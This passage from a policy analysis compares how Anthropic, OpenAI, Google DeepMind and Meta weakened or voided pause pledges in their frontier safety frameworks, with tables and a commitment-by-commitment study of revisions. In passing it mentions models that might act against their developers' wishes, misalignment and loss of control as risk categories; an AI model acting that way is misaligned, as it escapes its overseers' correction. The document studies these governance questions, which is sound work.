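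Williams and Freund assess the new policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), written for the research organisation GovAI. They agree that no company can solve the problem alone, but they think Anthropic gave up something valuable, because a pause would have been a large enough sacrifice to show that the company took the danger seriously, and it might have spurred others to act. A report calling the risk unacceptably high would not get the same reaction if the company released the model anyway. They also argue that if only common rules can fix the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for them.

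A commenter on LessWrong made this last point more sharply, arguing that Anthropic treats the lack of political will as outside its control, when the heads of AI companies help to create that will and could tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Another commenter replied that the new policy already does a good deal for regulation because it publishes the risks, sets out what the whole industry would need to do and prepares for outside auditors. A few months later Anthropic endorsed a coordinated pause, which partly answers the first commenter's complaint, but it still did not offer to pause first.

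### Are risk reports a fair exchange?

Anthropic replaced the pledge with two regular documents. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, it lists goals for security and other safety work and publicly grades its progress. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, it assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it went ahead with them.

Karnofsky expects better results from goals that people think they can reach. In a five-kilometre run, he says, he would do better trying to beat his own record than the world record. Making the ASL-3 filters hard to get around was an ambitious goal, but staff managed it. Security work for ASL-3 went less smoothly because people disagreed about the goal. The next level was so daunting that staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make small improvements and hope that the deadline never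 came.

He has also seen written reports influence everyday decisions. After Anthropic published an account of its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, staff considering a change to the filters would often point out that they would have to explain it in the next update. No one had forbidden the change, but the prospect of justifying it in public made people more careful.

The weakness, as Williams and Freund point out, is that Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published reports. Version 3.0 required outside review only if the model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields that affect international security, and Anthropic had also removed a significant amount from the report. Karnofsky says the threshold should ideally have been lower, and that the company was already trying out reviews voluntarily. He also admits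 the policy does little to guarantee good reports. He is counting on Anthropic to set a high standard and on outsiders to embarrass companies that fall short.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably, largely because of the new documents. But a company can publish its risks and also promise to stop if they become too great, so their praise does not explain why Anthropic had to choose between the two. Karnofsky replies that staff would not know which plan to follow if the roadmap set out achievable improvements while the old policy required whatever would make the risk very low. That is a reasonable argument about the roadmap, but he concedes that the reports conflict less with the old policy. His remaining worry about the reports is that the threat of a pause would distort them.

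### Is it better to drop a promise nobody will keep?

Karnofsky does not believe that any leading AI company would pause for long, on its own, because of a policy like this. If he is right, the old pledge gave the public a false sense of security, and removing it was more honest.

Williams and Freund reach a similar view by comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, but then it would have fallen behind. Or it could have kept the pledge and relied on an existing escape clause, which allowed it to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. That would have tempted it to argue that its model added little risk, even if this wasn't true. They prefer Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge, give its reasons and offer something in return.

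Critics on LessWrong argue that Anthropic's honesty in 2026 does not make up for the impression it gave earlier. One wrote that a company has made no commitment if it can change it whenever it likes. On that view, Anthropic should have told people from the start that it was publishing an internal plan. Karnofsky replies in his essay that the revision took a year of hard work, so the company can hardly change its commitments whenever it likes. But that work took place inside the company, and nobody outside could have stopped the revision.

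METR's 2023 proposal shows what stricter conditions for abandoning a safety commitment might have looked like. METR accepted that careful companies might one day have to keep going because reckless ones would not stop. Before using this exception, a company was supposed to try everything else, including lobbying intensively for regulation. It then had to tell its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks such a declaration would have alarmed nobody and taught other companies that they could scrap their promises without consequence. He may be right about the public reaction, but Anthropic avoided having to make the declaration by rewriting its policy before reaching that point.

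Many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that others will copy the weaker promise without the new reports. Zvi Mowshowitz asks in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Mowshowitz also describes outsiders who now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety but nothing that would seriously interfere with business.

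### Where the two readings part

The two sides agree on more than the words "retreat" and "correction" suggest. Hermle and Leicht expected companies to abandon voluntary pledges under pressure, and Karnofsky thinks no company would have kept a promise to pause unilaterally. He also writes, "We can't leave this up to the companies", which is consistent with FLI's conclusion.

The two sides disagree first about how much the companies gave up. FLI describes firm pledges that companies have weakened or voided, while Anthropic's defenders point to the old escape clause and say the pledge was always conditional. Comparing the old and new texts should show who is closer to the truth. It also matters whether the changes to the pause pledges are typical of the revisions. Companies that were learning from experience would presumably tighten some rules while loosening others, whereas steadily loosening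 the most expensive rules would look much more like retreat.

How companies act will also help show which reading is right. If they still delay models that they cannot make safe, the missing promise matters less, but if they release them anyway, Russell's fears will look better founded. Evidence about the effects of conditional pledges also bears on both readings. FLI's reviewers expect these pledges to lower every company's standards to those of the least careful. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, and according to Williams and Freund, the company promises a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguards if the costs are comparable. Such a promise could raise standards if some company is willing to lead.

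Finally, they disagree about how to bring in government regulation. Karnofsky thinks governments find it much easier to require what companies already do, so he wants companies to develop good practices that laws can later make compulsory. Hermle and Leicht feared that this approach would let companies shape the laws that govern them, and that politicians who saw many safety policies would conclude that the problem was already under control.

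## What happened to the pause pledges at the four companies

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) used the phrase "weakened or voided" for two different outcomes. A company weakens a pause pledge if it keeps the duty to stop but softens the wording, raises the threshold that triggers it or adds an exception, and voids the pledge if it removes the duty. By this test, OpenAI and Google DeepMind weakened their pledges. Anthropic replaced its general duty to pause with a much narrower one. According to FLI, Meta replaced its only automatic halt.

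FLI's word "unilaterally" is less accurate. Of the four companies, only OpenAI, in its 2023 pledge, had plainly promised to stop regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic had made an exception in case rivals were careless, and Google DeepMind had reserved the right to do something other than pause. Meta had promised to halt only if its model made possible a disaster that other tools did not.

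### Anthropic's pledge before 2026

Anthropic's old pledge was the most detailed of the four. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, Anthropic committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable.

Anthropic first checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one its staff had fully assessed. A model met this test if it had four times the effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, or if six months of progress in techniques such as fine-tuning and prompting had accumulated. Any model that met either condition went through a full assessment. If staff could not show that the model was still well short of a threshold, the company would "act as though the model has surpassed" it, even without proof of danger.

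The model then needed the ASL-3 safeguards. If they weren't ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve quicker measures that gave the same assurance. If those also fell short, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer a less capable one or, if the problem was security, delete the model's weights. In the meantime, it would not train another model of equal or greater ability. Anthropic wrote, "We will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard."

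Under this policy, only missing security measures could stop training, while missing filters could delay a release. Alder, the invented company whose filters were three months late, would have had to delay its launch but could have continued training.

Anthropic had written these steps for ASL-3 and was less exact about more dangerous models. It expected to need ASL-4 security, strong enough to keep out hackers working for governments, once a model could substantially help a state's weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI research. It had not set out the ASL-4 standards in full, but it promised to define the necessary safeguards before training or releasing any model that reached those thresholds.

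In the same document, Anthropic called its required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Nine months later, it would no longer promise the hardest of them on its own.

The exception for rivals was in a footnote to the rule that changes to the policy needed the board's approval. If another developer had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", since its own model would add little to the danger. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

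Anthropic's defenders are therefore right that the pledge was already conditional, but the company's staff don't seem to have presented it that way. The commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* who recalled staff talking about the mast had asked them about an earlier, vaguer assurance that Anthropic would not advance the state of the art in AI. Many disputed that the company had ever promised this, but said the scaling policy was an explicit commitment.

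### What Anthropic put in its place

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what other companies do from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic hopes to advance the recommendations by example and by lobbying, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because a pause by careful developers could let careless ones set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for, so it rewrote the policy in advance rather than invoking the old footnote to drop the pledge.

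The split makes little difference for the dangers that Anthropic already guards against. For models that could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and it expects to meet its own recommendation for the industry. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic "dropped its pause commitment", but they also stress that it did not lower any existing safeguard.

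The difference between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it plans to do itself is much larger for models that could help expert teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a model be able to make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers could not misuse or steal it. That would probably require security at about the fourth level on RAND's scale. Anthropic itself plans only to extend ASL-3 protection to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them.

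Under version 2.2, Anthropic expected a similar threshold to require ASL-4 standards and promised not to train or release models at that threshold without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 lets the company go ahead with its own plan even if the industry recommendation is not met.

The gap is similar for models that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic says it will fund ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, and test its models for dangerous tendencies. But it says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced". Some of these plans come from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as "not hard commitments".

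Anthropic also changed the test its managers apply before going ahead. Under the old policy, they had to decide whether the safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. They now explain in a Risk Report whether the benefits of the company's models justify the risks. They could conclude that the benefits justify even high risks, although Anthropic promises to say openly when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

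### When Anthropic must still delay

Anthropic kept a duty to delay, but only for models it calls "highly capable". Version 3.0 defines these as models that could do or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic uses the same test for outside review. A model that can help design a new biological weapon does not trigger the duty to delay unless it also meets this test.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, what it must do depends on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that none is close behind, it must delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has catastrophic risk under control. This requirement lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If the race is close but Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make a convincing case for that model's safety, Anthropic must delay until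 its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

But if several companies are equally advanced and one of them is careless, Anthropic doesn't have to delay. The same is true if it can't tell how careful its rivals are, because it has to delay only when the evidence is clear or strong. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and says it will use its best judgement.

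Version 3.0 therefore reversed the default. Previously, Anthropic had to stop unless a careless rival gave it grounds for an exception, and to use that exception it would have had to deliberately decide to lower its safeguards and acknowledge the overall danger. Now it may continue unless it is well ahead or all its serious rivals are careful, so a single careless rival at the front of the race is enough to remove the duty to stop.

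Anthropic did tighten one rule. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve each Risk Report and any resulting plans, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. But if an argument from marginal risk "plays a major role in a decision to move forward", the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. The old footnote required the board's approval to lower safeguards, but only consultation with the Trust.

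When Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high and relies partly on this argument, it must also write a fuller report that compares its models and safeguards with its competitors', explains how the comparison affected its decision, and describes what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. These requirements resemble the old footnote's conditions but are more specific.

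The approval rule makes it harder for executives to use rivals as an excuse, but it does not give the board or the Trust a veto over every dangerous model. Under the policy, executives can still go ahead on their own authority if they conclude that a model's benefits outweigh its risks and rivals play only a small part in their reasoning.

### Anthropic's later versions

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by early July but did not restore the old pledge. Version 3.1, from 2 April 2026, came closest, by stating that Anthropic remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. Anthropic said it added this because readers had noticed that some of the new wording was unclear, and that it had been equally free to pause under version 3.0.

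In the added passage, which also appears in version 3.4, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even in cases its commitments on competitors do not cover. Anthropic could keep this promise by considering a pause and deciding against it.

In version 3.2, on 29 April, Anthropic let the Long-Term Benefit Trust ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and required its approval for the choice of reviewers. Version 3.0 already required the Trust's approval for decisions based largely on marginal risk. FLI's reviewers received version 3.2, but Anthropic had replaced it with version 3.3 on 26 May, before FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. This does not affect FLI's finding, because Anthropic did not change its duties to delay in version 3.3. It did rewrite the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, but no duty to delay depends on that threshold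 any more.

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, the day after FLI published the Index, affects the pledge more directly. In it, Anthropic revised the threshold for automated AI research, and that threshold now determines which models count as "highly capable". The revision therefore changes what triggers the remaining duty to delay.

The threshold has always involved a doubling of the speed of AI progress. In version 2.2, Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold each year between 2018 and 2024, so two years' progress in one year would mean a factor of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000. In version 3.4, Anthropic replaced that fixed baseline with comparisons to the pace it would otherwise expect and to the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much to the research. If the baseline were a ninefold gain each year, the threshold would be about an 81-fold gain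 in one year.

The test also requires it to be plausible that AI's own contribution to the research explains much of the doubling in speed, and that progress will accelerate further if the trend continues. Anthropic says the threshold would not be crossed if, for example, AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would be without them but other factors slowed it by as much, so that overall progress stayed steady. In that case, the duty to delay would not apply.

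The threshold also counts as crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is hard to say whether the trigger is now stricter or looser overall, and Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Because the trigger is so hard to define and Anthropic has redefined it more than once within months, outsiders have little basis for holding the company to its pledge.

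Anthropic announced the change to its pledge in the introduction to version 3.0 of its policy. Its policy page links to marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, which dropped the pledge. A comparison of two such different documents might have been hard to read, but without one, readers have to find the removed clauses themselves.

"Voided" fairly describes Anthropic's promise to stop at the higher thresholds, but not its existing protections against known weapons, which the company still promises to maintain.

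### OpenAI's exception for rivals

OpenAI's first framework contained the clearest of the four companies' pause pledges. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, dates the framework to 18 December 2023 and summarises it as limiting the release or development of models according to their level of risk.

OpenAI rated the danger from each model as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the remaining risk was medium or lower, and continue developing one only if that risk was high or lower. The pledge was fully unilateral because it had no exception for what competitors did.

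OpenAI replaced these rules on 15 April 2025 with version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It dropped the two lower levels and kept High, which requires safeguards before release, and Critical, which also requires them during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model, so it promised to halt further development of any such model until it had. This is still a pause pledge, and on its own it is about as firm as the one it replaced.

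The main loss is a new clause on marginal risk, which lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer produces a system with High or Critical abilities and does not protect it comparably. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions the most important condition, that the overall risk must not increase. The framework's wording is slightly looser, ruling out only a meaningful increase in the risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also rigorously confirm that the rival's system has changed the situation and publicly announce that it is lowering its requirements. It must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

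Suppose a competitor releases an unfiltered model that can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, and OpenAI has a similar model whose filters don't yet meet its own standard. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could not have released its model until it had reduced the remaining risk to medium. Under version 2, it could argue that anyone who wants such help can already get it from the competitor, announce a lower standard and release its model with the weaker filters. Its model would still be better protected than the competitor's, but that is a low bar because the competitor's has no filters.

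OpenAI's exception closely resembles the footnote in Anthropic's old policy, but is tighter in some ways. Anthropic could act if a rival was merely about to cross a threshold, and it did not promise to remain safer than that rival. Between April 2025 and February 2026, the two companies had similar pledges to stop unless a careless competitor gave them a reason not to, though only OpenAI's had replaced a stricter one.

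FLI also objects to the power of OpenAI's leaders to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that recommends which safeguards a model needs. Under version 2, the leaders can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. This weakens the pledge, because the executives who want to launch a model can also decide that it is safe enough. But it is not evidence of a retreat, because OpenAI did not introduce this power in 2025. Under the 2023 framework, the chief executive or a delegate already made the decisions, and the board could reverse them.

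OpenAI presented version 2 as an improvement, promising in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) "stronger requirements" for what counts as reducing a risk sufficiently and clearer guidance on how it would make decisions. An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomes the more sensible structure and the attention to models that might act against the company's wishes when staff use them internally. But it criticizes OpenAI for generally not specifying how confident it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

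That criticism applies to the pledge even when no rival is involved, because a promise to wait for adequate safeguards depends on what the company accepts as adequate. The 2023 rules had the same problem, since OpenAI's own staff estimated the remaining risk. "Weakened" describes OpenAI's change accurately, because the duty to stop remains at both levels and the exception has conditions that outsiders could at least partly check.

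### OpenAI's statements since the Index

OpenAI has published several documents that could be mistaken for a new version of the pledge. The first, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, came out in May 2026, before the Index, and deals with legal requirements such as the European Union's AI Act. In it, OpenAI says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework for the most serious risks, including where its own practices go beyond the law.

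A revision of the pledge itself became likely in August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's systems had also been involved in a security incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and would update the framework to cover safeguards throughout training and release.

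This was the first serious test of OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level. Some training and testing of Astra continued in computing environments that met OpenAI's strictest new security rules. A significant amount of other work stayed paused until staff could bring it up to the same standard. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether those rules are adequate safeguards for a Critical model, which OpenAI decides for itself under the framework.

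On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. The company was still using the April 2025 framework, including the exception for rivals. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards at each stage of a model's life. OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests and monitors their behaviour when its own staff use them, and adds protection against misuse by customers after release. These measures may make models safer, but describing them does not commit OpenAI to stopping when they fall short.

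### Google DeepMind's change from "would" to "may"

Google DeepMind never promised quite as much. In version 1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, the company wrote that if a model set off an early warning before the right protections were ready, it would put further deployment or development on hold or take additional steps, such as running more precise tests. Either way, it was supposed to make sure that no model reached a dangerous level of ability without adequate security, and that it did not release such a model without adequate safeguards.

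In version 2, from February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its response "may" involve pausing deployment or development if the available safeguards might not be enough. This wording presents a pause only as a possibility, whereas a company that says it "would" pause or find an equally safe alternative has accepted a duty to do so.

Google DeepMind also described its safeguards in version 2 as recommendations for the industry, and said its own use of them may depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. This gave it more freedom than OpenAI's exception did two months later. OpenAI has to identify a particular rival's system, confirm that it lacks comparable safeguards and announce its decision. Google DeepMind set itself no such conditions and could point to the general state of the industry. Anthropic made much the same distinction between company plans and industry recommendations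 a year later, but it specified when it would still have to delay.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a provision on marginal risk in version 3.0 of its framework, so that the danger from other companies' models could also affect its decisions. When METR compared the companies' frameworks that December, it still found conditions for halting both release and development.

Version 3.1 followed on 17 April 2026. FLI praises Google DeepMind's updated framework for covering manipulation, misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) and the company's internal use of its models. But FLI also asks the company to undo its backsliding, and says it remains unclear which body inside the company could halt a release independently of senior executives. Even if Google DeepMind restored the word "would", outsiders still wouldn't know who had the authority to carry out the promise.

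Google DeepMind weakened its pause pledge but did not void it, at least in the versions up to 3.0. As with OpenAI, much of the weakening happened well before the headlines, since Google DeepMind had made the pause optional 17 months earlier. Only Anthropic and Meta made their most important changes in 2026.

### Meta's automatic halt

Meta used the bluntest language. Under its earlier Frontier AI Framework, which it updated to version 1.1 in July 2025, it would not release a model it rated high risk and would stop developing one it rated critical. METR counted both rules among the halting conditions it found in 2025.

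Meta's trigger for stopping development was narrow, however. A model counted as critical only if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta had identified, and if Meta could not reduce that risk enough for the release it was planning. If a competitor's model already made the same scenario possible, Meta could say its own model did not uniquely enable it, and that the halt therefore did not apply. Meta would not have needed a separate exception for rivals' releases.

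Meta replaced its earlier framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 7 April 2026. The new framework still covers chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and adds loss of control, the risk that people become unable to direct or stop an AI system. Meta announced it the next day in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), calling it "significantly updated and more rigorous".

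That description is compatible with FLI's point that Meta had replaced its only "hard halt", because a company can study more dangers, and more carefully, while giving itself more choice about how to respond to them. On FLI's account, "voided" is a reasonable word for what happened to the automatic stop to development. But Meta gave up less protection than the word suggests, because the old halt had a narrow trigger and might never have applied in a market full of similar models.

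Meta does not appear to have reversed the change. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve companies' frameworks and counted nine from Anthropic, four from Google DeepMind and two each from OpenAI and Meta. The collection extends to at least July 2026, and its totals imply that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had published no version newer than the ones FLI reviewed. Anthropic had issued a new version by then, which adjusted the trigger for its remaining duty without bringing back the old one.

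| Company | Old trigger and duty | New trigger and duty | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 2.2 (May 2025): if it cannot show that a model is well below a threshold, provide the required safeguards or restrict release and training. It may lower the safeguards if a rival crosses a threshold without equivalent ones. | Version 3.0 (February 2026), trigger revised in 3.4 (July 2026): delay a "highly capable" model if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures. Otherwise, it has no duty to delay. | Voided at the higher thresholds, with a narrower conditional duty in its place. Existing safeguards remain. |
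| OpenAI | Beta (December 2023): release only if the remaining risk is medium or lower. Continue development only if it is high or lower. | Version 2 (April 2025): have safeguards before release at High and during development at Critical. It may lower them, under set conditions, if a rival's comparable system lacks them. | Weakened from a unilateral pledge to a conditional one. |
| Google DeepMind | Version 1 (May 2024): if a warning comes before protections are ready, put release or development on hold, or take other steps to the same end. | Version 2 (February 2025): a hold is something the response "may" involve, and safeguards may depend on the rest of the industry. Version 3.0 (September 2025) added marginal risk. FLI still saw backsliding after version 3.1 (April 2026). | Weakened, mostly in 2025. |
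| Meta | Version 1.1 (July 2025): do not release a high-risk model. Stop developing a model that uniquely enables a catastrophe if Meta cannot reduce the risk enough. | Version 2 (April 2026): covers more dangers, but according to FLI replaces the "hard halt". | Automatic halt voided, on FLI's account, though its trigger was always narrow. |

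## Whether revisions weaken more than they strengthen

The pause clauses take up only a few paragraphs of long documents, so a company could loosen them while tightening most of the rest. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, tested this in September 2026 by comparing successive versions of the companies' frameworks one commitment at a time. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework's binding text. But that figure leaves out everything the companies added, and it varies widely between companies.

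### How Zhu counted the changes

Twelve companies have published frameworks, and seven of them had issued at least two labelled versions by the time of the study. Those seven had made nineteen revisions in total, of which Zhu traced twelve. Anthropic had published marked-up comparisons for five of the other seven revisions, so readers could already see every edit. The last two were a 2025 update by Anthropic and version 2 of Google DeepMind's framework. Omitting the Google DeepMind revision matters here because that version changed "would" pause to "may" pause.

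Zhu counted as a commitment any sentence in which a company says what it must, will, aims to or may do. Zhu treated descriptions of current practice, such as "we test every model", as firm promises. Zhu then recorded each commitment in the older version as unchanged, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated, and each one found only in the newer version as an addition. This produced 710 entries.

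A change is material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who is responsible, how firm the promise is, how much the company will disclose, or what a test result obliges the company to do. The four levels of firmness, from strongest to weakest, are "will", "aim to", "may" and "recommend". Renumbering a clause or rewording it at the same strength doesn't count as a material change.

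One of Google DeepMind's thresholds illustrates Zhu's method. In version 2, a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3 dropped the "2x" and replaced the fixed period with "historical rates". Zhu recorded this as a weakened threshold. Under Zhu's rules, dropping the "2x" might not count as a weakening by itself, since "e.g." marks it as an illustration. But the company also removed the fixed baseline and the word "can". Without "can", the threshold applies only once a model has actually sped up AI development.

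### What the 75% leaves out

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Weakened share of changes to existing commitments | Weakened share of all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 82% | 59% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 93% | 65% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 94% | 71% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 71% | 53% |
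| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 38% | 22% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 46% | 14% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 69% | 43% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 73% | 46% |
| xAI, two drafts of February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | 63% | 50% |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 25% | 11% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | 71% | 55% |
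| All twelve | 230 | 77 | 173 | 75% | 48% |

The rows add up to 307 changes to existing commitments, one more than the 306 in Zhu's text. The mismatch comes from Google DeepMind's version 3.0 and doesn't change the overall percentage.

The older versions contained roughly 540 commitments. Companies left about 230 unchanged, weakened another 230 or removed them from their frameworks, and strengthened 77. An existing commitment was therefore about three times as likely to be weakened or removed as to be strengthened.

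The companies also added 173 commitments. If these count as changes, weakenings make up about 48% of the total, and the companies strengthened or added slightly more commitments (250) than they weakened (230). But a third of the additions came from Meta, and without its revision, the share of weakenings rises to 55%.

Zhu's method also raises the 75% figure by counting a commitment as weakened when it became stronger in one way and weaker in another. Leaving out these 54 mixed cases lowers the share to 70%, and counting them all as strengthened would lower it to about 58%.

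The other feature is harder to correct for. A promise that already says "will" is at the top of the scale, so a change of wording can only make it less firm. If a company rewrites its framework from scratch, every detail it drops counts as a weakening of an old commitment, while many new details count as additions. A rewrite that left the framework about as strict as before could therefore produce a majority of weakenings among the old commitments. Zhu accepts that there was no reason to expect equal numbers of weakenings and strengthenings.

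### Why an addition may not make up for a loss

Treating the 48% as the true figure would be just as misleading, because that assumes each new promise makes up for a lost one. If Alder, the invented company, replaced its promise to delay a model without filters with three promises about reviews and reports, it would have two more commitments than before, but nothing would keep the dangerous model off the market.

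Additions can also be very weak. Zhu counts anything from "must" to "may" as a commitment and gives every commitment equal weight, which was probably unavoidable. A statement that a company may consult experts therefore counts as much as a promise to stop training, and neither percentage measures how much protection the public gained or lost.

Some additions replace earlier commitments, as Anthropic intended its Risk Reports to do in version 3.0, but counting changes cannot show whether the new commitments make up for the ones they replaced.

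The choice of measure hardly matters for Anthropic and OpenAI, because weakenings were a majority of changes in every revision Zhu traced for the two companies, even when additions are counted. When Anthropic loosened its pause pledge in version 3.0 and OpenAI loosened its own in version 2, each also loosened most of the other commitments it altered. OpenAI strengthened only two existing commitments and Anthropic four. This fits the retreat reading better than the correction reading.

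Google DeepMind and Meta fit the pattern of weakening less well. In its latest revision, Google DeepMind strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened six. Meta strengthened thirteen, weakened eleven, and added 57 new ones. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) can still be right that both companies weakened their pause commitments, since its finding concerns only that kind of clause. But neither framework weakened across the board in 2026, and Google DeepMind had done most of its loosening the year before.

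### Were the changes quiet?

WBUR's interviewer described the companies as "quietly" backing away from safety protocols. To measure this, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. The account could be a change log, an announcement or a marked-up comparison. Employees' personal writing didn't count, so Karnofsky's long essay on Anthropic's version 3.0 did not affect the result.

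Many changes were neither fully announced nor silent. Microsoft, for example, had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve. In its change log, it mentioned "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader would learn that the timetable had changed, but not that Microsoft now allowed itself twice as long between discussions. Zhu calls this a partial announcement, which counts as silent under the strict measure but not the lenient one.

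For Anthropic's revision from version 2.2 to 3.0, Zhu found 86 material changes, including additions. Anthropic clearly announced 28, partially announced 31 and did not identify the other 27. The strict rate is therefore:

(27 + 31) / 86 = 0.67

The lenient rate is 27 of 86, or 31%. Across the eight revisions that came with any account, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate was 30%, and the strict rate was no lower after California's law took effect. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so they have no rate.

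These figures depend on how finely Zhu divides the text. If a company replaces three related promises and mentions only the general topic, Zhu may record three partial announcements where a reader might see only one change. When Zhu grouped the changes by section of the framework, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Longer explanations did not make revisions much clearer. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long but contained only three separate items. Google DeepMind explained version 3.1 in 358 words and six items, and had the lowest strict rate, at 48%. Accounts with more items generally omitted less, though eight revisions are too few to be sure of the pattern.

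Three of the four companies disclosed their most important changes, so "quietly" is the wrong word for them. Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up its unilateral commitments. OpenAI listed its new exception for rivals as item 11 in its change log. Meta stated in its log that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

Google DeepMind is harder to defend. In the two revisions that Zhu traced, the company weakened 23 commitments without clearly announcing any of the changes. In version 3.0, for instance, it dropped the "2x" but told readers that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

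Anthropic also made one silent change to its pause pledge. In its first policy, it promised to pause scaling or delay new models whenever it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. In October 2024, it replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" until the safeguards were ready. Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account of that revision. So the pledge Anthropic publicly abandoned in 2026 was already weaker than the original.

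Several of the other silent changes affected outsiders' ability to check on the companies. In 2023, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. In version 2, it kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its change log covers this change. Anthropic moved its plans for security audits from its main policy to a separate compliance document and did not say in its announcement where to find them.

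### Are companies quieter about bad news?

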